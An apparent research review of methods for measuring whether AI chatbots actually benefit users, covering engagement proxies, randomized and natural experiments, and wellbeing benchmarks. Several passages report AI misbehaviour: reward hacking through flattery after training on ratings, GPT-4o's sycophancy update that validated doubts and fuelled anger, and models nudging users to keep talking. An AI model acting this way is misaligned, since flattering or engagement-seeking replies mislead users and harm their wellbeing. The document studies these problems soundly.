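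Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a dinner, and her net benefit is the plan's value in points minus one point for each minute she spends. She gets a plan worth 10 points in 5 minutes, a net gain of 5. If the company improves the recipes, she spends 7 minutes and gets a plan worth 15, a net gain of 8. If it instead leaves the recipes alone and ends every reply with a tempting offer to tell her more, she spends 12 minutes and gets a plan worth 11, a net loss of 1. Engagement rises with both changes, but it rises more with the second, which leaves her worse off than if she hadn't asked.

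The model also predicts that a platform can push engagement steadily upward until users suddenly quit altogether. This partly supports using retention as a metric. Someone who notices that a product is wasting her time can leave, so returning for months is better evidence of benefit than staying for hours. OpenAI's stated preference for return visits over time spent makes sense for this reason. But users who haven't noticed the problem, or who can't stop, also keep returning, and their visits look like those of satisfied users.

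### Products that people wish nobody had

Even someone who understands her own interests perfectly may keep using a product that makes her worse off, because everyone else uses it. Suppose a student's wellbeing would be 0 in a world without TikTok. If all her friends use it, her wellbeing is −10 if she joins and −50 if she stays off and gets left out. She is right to join, and she would want compensation for the 40 points she would lose by quitting alone, but she would also pay to make TikTok disappear, since that would bring her back to 0.

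Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students, using experiments with real incentives. TikTok and Instagram benefited consumers by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but the effect on welfare was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. In a 2024 draft of the paper, 57% of students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. Users would have paid an average of $24 to get rid of TikTok and $6 to get rid of Instagram.

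Some uses of AI are competitive, and people may adopt them for fear of being left out. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, measured how much about 2,000 parents in the US, Canada and the UK would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay much more when they believed more other teenagers were using AI. The researchers are concerned that such pressure can spread a technology even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban.

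The survey asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI while their classmates and colleagues kept it. Some of the $172 billion may therefore be the value of not falling behind. People who used AI at work valued it more. This could be because AI makes their work better or because they would look slow without it beside colleagues who still had it, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

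### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Users had asked for money to do this, which suggests they expected to lose something by leaving. Yet those who left reported higher wellbeing than those who stayed. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though they also watched more television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarized.

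After the experiment, participants who had gone without Facebook used it much less and placed a lower value on it. This matters more to the argument than the wellbeing scores do, because it doesn't depend on trusting questionnaires over choices. Participants may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, their first answers were a poor guide to how much Facebook improved their lives, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional metrics may overstate consumer surplus.

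Defenders of revealed preference can reply that people care about more than how they feel. Someone who values being well informed could reasonably want payment for leaving Facebook even if she expected to be happier without it, and the participants did become less informed. But this does not explain why they valued Facebook less afterwards. Participants may also have wanted to believe that quitting did them good, as in the trial that took away ChatGPT, and the weeks before an election might be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook. Even if people overvalue Facebook, it may still be worth something to them.

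The closest AI equivalent to the Facebook study is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which found that deactivation slightly reduced loneliness but had no detectable effect on broader wellbeing. This is weaker evidence than the Facebook result that people's choices go against their own interests, since people who use ChatGPT mainly for productivity could sensibly accept a little more loneliness to get their work done.

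### What happens when a company trains on ratings

Ratings that track usefulness can stop doing so once a company trains its model to earn higher ratings. Suppose that users' ratings equal a reply's usefulness plus its flattery. At first, all of the model's replies are about equally flattering. One has 6 points of usefulness and 1 of flattery, and another has 8 and 1, so they score 7 and 9, and the more useful reply gets the higher rating. The company then trains the model to get higher ratings. It is easier to make replies more flattering than more useful, so the model starts writing replies with 5 points of usefulness and 6 of flattery. These score 11, which is higher than both earlier replies, although they are less useful than either.

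This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A study of the original replies would have correctly found that ratings predicted usefulness perfectly, but that finding would not have held for the replies produced after training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

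Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

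The problem with the A/B test was the outcome OpenAI measured, not selection bias, since the test was randomized. OpenAI's A/B tests relied on ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the company had just added to the model's training. A model that had learned to please people would therefore be expected to do well on these tests.

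OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment that doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The company also didn't measure whether users' lives got worse. What users think still matters, since user feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

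Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken a person's judgment. Some could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming her belief that she is the victim of a surveillance plot. In others, the user let Claude judge moral questions for her, such as whether her partner was a bad person, or make personal decisions, such as what to write in a breakup message. The researchers used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

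The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, and the same was true for moral judgments and for actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

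The ratings differed more when conversations contained signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on Claude's words or accepted its judgments against their own values gave ratings well below average. This difference is partly due to the definitions, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as one of the signs of harm in the second group. But it makes sense that ratings would reflect only the harms that users recognize, since someone who now believes in a plot against her has no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that confirmed it.

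These results show an association but don't establish that people prefer harmful replies. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Most of the flagged conversations had only the potential to do harm. The classification was also rough, since the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a scale with only four levels.

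Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training might encourage such replies. Companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that could weaken someone's judgment, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and kept the answer that a preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way made harmful replies neither much more nor much less common. So training on preferences doesn't inevitably make this problem worse, but this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, didn't reliably discourage harmful ones either.

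People may also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither had a visible effect on how they divided the money. Donations don't measure the giver's wellbeing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice was any good.

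### Mood during a conversation

A change in someone's mood seems closer to wellbeing than a rating does. In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic used a model to classify users' messages on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. The study found a slight improvement within single conversations, which is not evidence that people whose messages became more positive did better afterward.

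In the Canadian and French loneliness trials, which come closest to testing this, pleasant conversations with a chatbot didn't leave people less lonely by the end. But neither trial measured mood as Anthropic did, so they don't directly test its metric.

Some harmful conversations would probably score well. In *Who's in Charge?*, typical remarks from users who adopted false beliefs included "you've opened my eyes" and "this makes so much sense," which a classifier would probably count as positive. A helpful conversation could also score badly. Someone who admits for the first time that she has a drinking problem may end the conversation sadder than she started, but be better off for having had it.

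The data better support Anthropic's more modest claim that it found no clear sign of conversations spiraling downward. Even this applies mainly to typical users, because the study excluded extreme patterns of use and the reinforcement of delusions, and a small average improvement could hide a few people who got much worse. Claude resisted what users asked or said in fewer than 10% of these supportive conversations. So little resistance may have made people more comfortable, or it may have left some with mistaken views that a friend would have challenged.

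### Benchmarks for wellbeing

Several groups now test models directly for behavior expected to help or harm users. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 models. Some questions had correct answers, and other models graded the free-text replies to the rest. The benchmark covers seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. It combines the area scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a model for doing badly in any one area. For example, a model that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get about 77, rather than the ordinary average of 81. The highest score among the models tested was 72 out of 100.

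A score like this depends on a theory of what makes a life go well. The researchers based the first six areas on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. They added faith as a seventh, partly because of research on churchgoers, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a main part of it. Models did particularly badly on faith, so leaving it out would probably have raised their scores without changing anything they said to users.

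Scores also depend on the instructions a model receives. HumaneBench, built by Building Humane Technology, tests 15 models with 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, many models scored higher when told to prioritize humane principles, but most became harmful when told to disregard users' wellbeing, and only four kept their safeguards. A company could therefore truthfully report a model's good score and then sell a product whose hidden instructions make that model behave very differently.

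The most ambitious of these projects tests models in whole conversations instead of single prompts. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 tests, each for one behavior, such as recommending professional help or making a value judgment on the user's behalf. For each behavior, one model plays the user in six scenarios, half of them as a teenager, and another judges whether the model under test showed the behavior. With ten models tested, this makes 48,540 conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. In all but 1.7% of emotional conversations, they encouraged the user to keep talking. These were stress tests, so models may do better in ordinary conversations. But any such encouragement would raise the usage figures that companies cite as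 evidence of benefit.

The ImpactBench team checked its judge against human experts, who agreed with 80.5% of its verdicts and disagreed with 6.9%. This shows that the judge can usually identify whether a behavior occurred, but not that the behavior helps anyone. MIT Media Lab calls its tests "behavioral proxies" and describes linking them to real outcomes as an essential next step. The other two benchmarks don't appear to have been linked to real outcomes either.

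Trials give some support to individual tests. The models tested on ImpactBench did worst at supporting learning, often because they did the student's analytical work. In the Turkish trial, ordinary GPT-4 lowered exam scores and the guiding version didn't, so a model that passes this kind of test may be less likely to harm learning. But the guiding version didn't raise exam scores either, so passing isn't evidence that a model improves learning.

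Simulated students also have to keep talking, while real ones can ignore a tutor, as students in Tennessee often ignored Khanmigo.

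## Which study designs can separate benefit from self-selection?

To separate benefit from self-selection, researchers need a difference in AI use that the users didn't choose. They can create one with a lottery or find one caused by an event such as an outage or a sudden ban. Each design measures the benefit to a different set of people and depends on assumptions that can fail.

### Randomizing access

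The most direct design is to randomize who gets the system, as in the Illinois wellness study and the Mexican trial of Mindsurf. This works best when the control group can't get the system elsewhere. Jones and colleagues could keep their control group out of iThrive, but it is harder to keep people away from chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get help from AI without looking for it. Participants can also use commercial AI tools after hours or pick up information from people in the other group.

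Suppose an AI tutor adds 10 points to the exam score of anyone who uses it. If 90% of the group with access use it and 50% of the control group find a similar tutor on their own, the groups will differ by only 4 points. Researchers who know both rates can divide 4 by the difference between them, 0.40, and recover the 10 points. But if the control group hides its use because the rules forbade it, they will divide by 0.90 and report 4.4. Researchers therefore do better to ask about forbidden use without penalizing honest answers, or to check the answers against usage records.

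### Randomizing an invitation

An encouragement design leaves everyone free to use the system and randomizes only an invitation, a reminder or a discount. Suppose an invitation raises the share of people using a chatbot from 20% to 60%, and the invited group ends up with wellbeing 0.04 SD higher. About 20% of people would have used the chatbot anyway, and 40% wouldn't use it even if invited. The invitation changes nothing for these groups, so the difference must come from the remaining 40%, who use the chatbot only because they were invited. The effect on them is 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10 SD. The trial doesn't show how much the chatbot helps the 20% who needed no invitation, who are probably the most enthusiastic users.

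This calculation assumes that the invitation affects wellbeing only through use of the chatbot. Suppose the invitation includes the claim that talking about worries is good for you, and some people respond by phoning a friend. If this raises the invited group's average wellbeing by 0.01 SD, the difference between the groups becomes 0.05 SD and the estimated effect becomes 0.125 SD, a quarter too high. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any such side effect by two and a half. A bland invitation is therefore safer, though fewer people will take it up. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't put anyone off using the chatbot, as it would if a user got tired of reminders and deleted the app.

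The main obstacle to this design is its size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.04 SD, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The trial therefore needs almost 20,000 people, or about 24,500 if a fifth of them drop out. If researchers could assign the chatbot directly and everyone complied, they would be trying to detect the full 0.10 SD and would need only about 1,600 people per group. Few research teams can recruit and survey 20,000 people, so few such studies exist.

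The French trial was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 SD from the assignment. But people in both groups could decide how often to talk to an AI. If the assignment had moved 40% of participants to daily conversations, those conversations would have needed an effect of 0.15 SD (0.06 divided by 0.4) for the trial to detect it reliably. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to ask both groups on how many days they had personal conversations, which is the information needed for this calculation.

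A more persuasive invitation reduces the number of participants a trial needs. An invitation that raised use by 80 percentage points instead of 40 would cut the required sample to a quarter. Measuring everyone's wellbeing before the trial also reduces the required sample. If earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts the sample roughly in half.

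A stricter standard of evidence has the opposite effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives can mislead a young field. That threshold would raise the 9,800 to about 16,600.

### Taking the system away

A deactivation experiment randomizes who gives up the system. It measures the system's current effect on existing users who would stop for the payment on offer. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* accepted only ChatGPT users who were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't do her job without AI would presumably refuse, so the sample would underrepresent the people who benefit most from it.

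The paper points out that deactivation experiments will become more necessary as fewer people go without AI. But the effect of losing a system is not always the reverse of the effect of gaining it. Someone who has come to depend on AI for her writing may do worse without it than if she had never started, in which case the experiment would overstate how much AI had helped her.

The design can also miss benefits that last. If researchers had taken Mindsurf away from the Mexican women after two months, they would probably have found little change, because the women had already learned the exercises. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a similar finding that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

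Longer breaks would help separate these possibilities, since someone who is only out of practice should improve as the break goes on. In the Stanford trial's daily surveys, the gap in social interactions between the two groups widened throughout the two weeks, so the trial may have been too short to show where the gap would settle.

### Randomizing tasks or people

In its coding trials, METR randomized tasks instead of people. Comparing developers with themselves removes the large differences in skill between them from the comparison, and 57 developers can supply more than 800 observations. The trials estimate the average effect of AI on the tasks that developers submit.

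The comparison assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect other tasks. If a developer uses AI on Monday to write a testing tool and then reuses the tool on Tuesday's task without AI, both tasks get faster and the difference between them shrinks. Randomizing tasks also can't show how AI affects outcomes measured for the whole person, such as how lonely she is at the end of the month or how well she can program unaided. And as METR's second trial showed, people may keep the tasks for which they most want AI out of the trial.

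METR is considering randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. This design would also capture the value of work that people take on only because they have AI, which comparing times on the same task leaves out. But even more developers might refuse to take part, and 57 developers would provide only 57 independent observations. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would prevent them from choosing tasks that suit AI, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because people may be willing to work without AI for a week but not for several months.

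### Staggering a rollout

An employer or university that plans to give everyone a system can randomize the order in which they get it. The people still waiting serve as the control group. This is often easier to accept than a permanent control group, because everyone eventually gets the system. The design measures how getting the system earlier affects everyone in the organization. It fails if managers choose the order, because they will tend to start with the most enthusiastic teams.

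Even when groups get the system in random order, the analysis can go wrong once some of them have had it for a while. Suppose two teams each complete 10 projects a month. Team A gets an AI tool in month two and completes 11 projects that month, then 13 in month three as it learns to use the tool. Team B gets the tool in month three and goes from 10 to 11. An analyst who uses Team A as the comparison for month three will see B improve by one project and A by two, and conclude that the tool reduced B's output by one project, when it actually helped both teams. Many standard regressions make this comparison automatically. Comparing each team only with teams that don't yet have the tool avoids the error.

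The experiment ends when the last team gets access. A three-month rollout can't show the tool's effect after a year unless the organization has some people wait that long. People who know their turn is coming may also postpone work until they get access, which would make the tool look better than it is.

### Feature tests and holdout groups

Technology companies already run many randomized trials, but these mostly compare versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. According to the paper, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. It also cites an earlier survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

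A feature test measures whether one version is better than another for current users, but not whether people would be better off with neither. If AI is an optional addition to a product such as a search engine or a word processor, the company could test this by randomly leaving the AI out for some users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) has no comparison group of non-users. It combines the 28-day trial, in which all 981 people used ChatGPT, with a survey of more than 4,000 users and automated analysis of over 3 million conversations.

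A two-week test is often long enough for a company to decide whether to launch a feature. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Most of the workshop's participants thought effects rarely change direction over time.

The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls for a random group of users, and the largest effect came from no longer penalizing clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. A chatbot that flatters its users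 is more like clickbait than a new button, so a two-week test might be particularly misleading about it.

To catch such reversals, companies can keep a long-run holdout group, a small random set of users who stay on the old version for months or years. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns that these groups can become less reliable over time. A website that recognizes people by their browser cookies will treat someone who deletes them as a new user and may put her in the other group. Survivorship is a worse problem, because if a new version drives away the people it annoys, those who remain will look more satisfied. To avoid this bias, companies can keep measuring everyone originally assigned, including those who have left, though they may have to contact those people by email.

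### Bans and outages

Sometimes an event takes AI away from people for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT. Several researchers then used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Because access was not randomized, the comparison assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed in step with that in the other countries. It measures the effect of the sudden block on all Italian programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT or who got around the block.

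The studies don't agree. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users were less likely to release software in the first two business days after the ban but quickly recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced developers, and found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to show some output in the two business days after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used France and Portugal for comparison, found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

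The last two findings point in opposite directions for apparently similar people. Both could be true, because a novice without a chatbot might submit code sooner but still accomplish less over a month. The studies also used different output measures and comparison groups, and someone who has recently joined GitHub may have programmed for years. But a natural experiment happens only once, and if three studies of the same ban can give three answers, any one of them is weak evidence about how much ChatGPT helped.

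Outages happen much more often. Wu compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026, and compared them with public records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. Programs already running kept trading as usual. The operators didn't create less of other kinds of software, which makes it less likely that the drop reflected a generally quiet day.

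This is good evidence that the operators used AI to write their programs. It is much weaker evidence of how much they gained, because releases rebounded on the third day, so the outage may only have delayed work. Most outages are also too short to affect anyone's skills or wellbeing. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, so people may have been unusually busy on those days anyway.

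Age limits could provide a better test of whether AI companions benefit users. In October 2025, Character.AI said that it would soon bar minors from open-ended chat. Researchers could compare people who were just over 18 when the ban took effect with people a few months younger, who should be similar in most other ways. This would measure the effect of open-ended chat on users around that age, if few of them had lied about their age.

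### Reading the effects in social media posts

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what happened in online communities when companies changed or withdrew AI companions. They collected 30 such events and analyzed 19, using posts from Reddit forums for products such as Replika. They used software to classify the posts for signs of distress, then compared the level of distress after each event with the trend before it, adjusting for changes in unrelated forums such as one about movies.

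For a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, the share would rise to about 5.5%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though the interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

These figures are about losing a companion, and distress at losing one doesn't show that people had been better off with it. Someone might grieve for a companion that had helped her or one she had come to depend on. The averages could also rise without anyone becoming more distressed, if upset users posted more and contented ones stayed quiet. Do and colleagues generally included an event only if there was evidence of a negative reaction or users had lost access altogether, so the sample probably overrepresents changes that upset people. The analysis also covers only the 14 days after each event.

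Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to measure the effect of starting to use an AI companion. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep," and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users on earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress with three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI at all. The Replika users' language afterwards showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking, but also more interest in other people.

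Matching users with non-users on a year of posts is much better than comparing the two groups once. It still can't account for events just before someone downloaded Replika, such as a breakup. The starting date is also uncertain, because people may use an app for months before they post about it. And people in a forum about AI companions may write about loneliness because others there do.

Researchers can randomize the use of AI companions. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use Replika, and an encouragement design would encourage people to use a companion without requiring it. Yuan and colleagues argue that randomization would be neither practical nor ethical, since people adopt companions for personal reasons and an imposed one would be artificial. A person assigned to Replika does differ from one who sought it out, but the argument is more convincing for people in crisis,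 where researchers could hardly justify withholding help or requiring an untested app.

### Demand effects and dropout

Researchers can reduce demand effects by recruiting without mentioning AI, as Angelucci and colleagues did in Mexico, or by giving the control group a comparable activity. The Stanford researchers asked their control group to give up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. Demand effects are least likely when people don't know about the experiment, as in most feature tests and natural experiments.

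The one-day break was also meant to prevent unequal dropout, but in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* only 74.3% of the one-day group completed the last survey of the main study, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. A method by the economist David Lee calculates how far this could have distorted the result in the best and worst cases.

The method assumes that everyone who completed the one-day version would also have completed the two-week version, which paid much more. The two-week group therefore includes surplus respondents who would not have completed the one-day version, and they make up 11.6 ÷ 85.9 = 13.5% of those who answered. Because the analyst can't identify them, she removes the loneliest 13.5% of the group and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and does the same with the least lonely 13.5%. If loneliness scores follow a bell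 curve, each removal shifts the group's average by 0.25 SD. A reduction in loneliness of 0.10 SD on that survey could therefore be anything from a reduction of 0.35 SD to an increase of 0.15 SD.

These are extreme cases, and using people's earlier scores would narrow the range. But the calculation shows how much a small effect can depend on assumptions about the people who left. Preventing dropout is much better, for example by paying people well for the final survey. Luettgau and colleagues did this and got 95% of their participants back.

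### Effects on people outside the trial

A trial can also misestimate an effect when one person's use of AI affects someone in the other group. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.10 SD because they see less of their friends, and the friends, who are in the control group, lose 0.06 SD for the same reason. The estimated loss would be only 0.04 SD. Benefits can spread to the control group too, as when a student explains to a classmate what an AI tutor taught her.

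Randomizing whole classes, workplaces or towns, as Song and Baicker did with stores, addresses this problem but requires a larger trial. If classes have 25 students and 5% of the variation in wellbeing is between classes, the required sample is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large. The encouragement trial that needed 9,800 people per group would need about 21,600. Researchers could also randomize what share of each class gets the system. If students without it do worse in classes where most people have it, the harm has spread to them.

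### Volunteers and ordinary users

People who join trials differ from everyday AI users, and they are paid to talk to a chatbot rather than doing so out of need. Researchers can compare participants with everyday users and give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. They can also randomize how much they offer people to join. If people who would join for $20 benefit as much as those who would join only for $100, people who never joined may benefit similarly.

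Weighting can't make up for kinds of tasks that a test left out. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI coding agent. A two-week test might cover routine debugging, but after the launch people might use the agent to move whole programs from one system to another. Analysts could give these jobs more weight if the test had included a few of them, but otherwise no amount of data about debugging will show how well the agent does them.

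### Average benefits and rare harms

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If an app raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD for 95% of its users and lowers it by 1 SD for the other 5%, the average is still a gain of 0.045 SD. Researchers can look for such harm by comparing the share of people in each study group who end up severely depressed, and by naming in advance the subgroups they most worry about. These checks still may not identify who was harmed, because the number of severe cases stays the same if the app cures one person and makes another ill.

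Detecting rarer harms takes far more people than most trials have. A rule of thumb in medical statistics is that if none of n people suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. If no one in a trial of 1,000 users has a suicidal crisis, the true rate could therefore still be 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 people among 100 million users. Only continued monitoring after launch can detect harms this rare. Chou and colleagues also recommend screenshots, user reports and human review for finding failures that don't show up in averages, though these can't show how often a crisis would have happened anyway.

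### Models that change before the results appear

A careful trial can take a year to run and publish, and by then the company may have replaced the model. An update during the trial is worse, because the result then averages the effects of two different systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the model version constant and report exactly which one they used.

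Even a clear result can become outdated when the model changes. To keep results current, researchers can run a continuous trial, as in medicine, adding each new model as a new group while keeping the same kind of control group. They can also test explanations that should still hold for later models. For example, the model version probably has less effect on whether people improve because they practice breathing exercises than on whether they enjoy talking to the model.

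### Choosing what to measure

Randomization makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't improve the measure researchers use to compare them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" to describe a solid causal result on a badly chosen measure.

Companies are aware of the problem. Chou and colleagues note that a longer session with a coding assistant could reflect delight or frustration. Some of them would judge each metric by its connection to the company's ultimate goals, such as long-term retention and revenue. This would eliminate metrics that don't predict whether customers stay. But retention is itself a proxy, so a company could follow this advice perfectly without learning whether its users are better off.

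Researchers should name the main outcomes before they see any results, or they may choose whichever ones happened to improve. Fréget and colleagues registered life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as primary outcomes, and meals eaten alone and meetings with friends as secondary outcomes. Readers can therefore tell which outcomes the trial was mainly designed to measure.

It also matters when and where a study measures outcomes. A student should take the exam without her AI tutor, and someone who has confided in a chatbot should answer questions about loneliness days later, in a survey outside the app. Questions asked in the chat window right after a kind reply are more likely to measure how the person felt about the reply than how lonely they are.

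Where possible, studies should include outcome measures that don't rely on the user's own report. Jones and colleagues used insurance claims and gym records, and a trial of a chatbot could use sleep trackers, exam grades or a friend's account of how often they met. But nobody else can observe how lonely a person feels, and outside measures may miss real improvements. The best evidence therefore combines self-reports with outside measures. If people say they are less lonely and their friends also report seeing them more, a demand effect is unlikely to explain the improvement.

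### When a full trial isn't possible

A small experiment can improve a large observational study. Suppose a company surveys 200,000 people and finds that chatbot users under 40 score 0.28 SD higher on wellbeing than similar non-users. It then runs a trial with 2,000 people under 40 and finds an effect of 0.10 SD, so the survey figure appears to be 0.18 SD too high. If users over 40 score 0.25 SD higher than similar non-users, the company can subtract the same 0.18 SD and estimate an effect of 0.07 SD for them.

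The correction assumes that the bias is the same in both age groups, which may not be true. Even if it is, the small trial's margin of error is about 0.09 SD either way with 1,000 people in each arm, so the effect on older users could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.16 SD. Several small trials among different kinds of people would be better than one because they would show how much the bias varies.

Researchers can also combine a short trial with long-term observational data, using a method called a surrogate index. They estimate from the observational data how short-term measures predict a later outcome, then apply this relationship to the short-term effects found in the trial. For example, suppose people who are one point less lonely after a month tend to be half a point less depressed after a year. If a treatment reduced loneliness by 0.2 points in the trial, researchers would predict that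 it reduces depression by 0.1 points.

For this to be right, the relationship must be causal and hold equally for the people in the trial, and the short-term measures must capture every way the system affects the later outcome. A chatbot could violate the last condition by making people less lonely this month while they slowly lose touch with their friends. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on how many ads to play at the music service Pandora, which tested observational methods for predicting long-term effects. Even with detailed controls, the methods often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. Participants from two organizations nevertheless said that such predictions usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results. That may be enough for a company choosing between features, but not for someone who wants to know how large a benefit is.

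Simulated users are a more speculative substitute. Chou and colleagues report that AI "digital twins" built from people's survey answers reproduced only some of the patterns that experiments had found in humans. They disagreed among themselves about whether simulations can replace experiments on real people. Simulations may help researchers decide which ideas to test in a trial, provided they also test a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random.

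| Design | What chance decides | Removes self-selection into use? | Removes demand effects? | Removes a bad proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random access | Who gets the system | Yes, among volunteers | Only partly, with an active control | No |
| Encouragement | Who gets an invitation | Yes, if the invitation acts only through use | Partly | No |
| Deactivation | Who gives it up | Yes, among users willing to stop | Partly, if the control group also takes a short break | No |
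| Randomized tasks | Which tasks allow AI | Yes, for tasks submitted and finished | No | No |
| Staggered rollout | Who gets it first | Yes, until the last group starts | No | No |
| Feature test with holdout | Who gets which version | Yes, but only compares versions | Mostly, if users don't notice | No |
| Ban or outage | Nothing | Yes, if the timing is unrelated to users' lives | Mostly | No |
| Matched social media posts | Nothing | Only for measured differences | Mostly | No |
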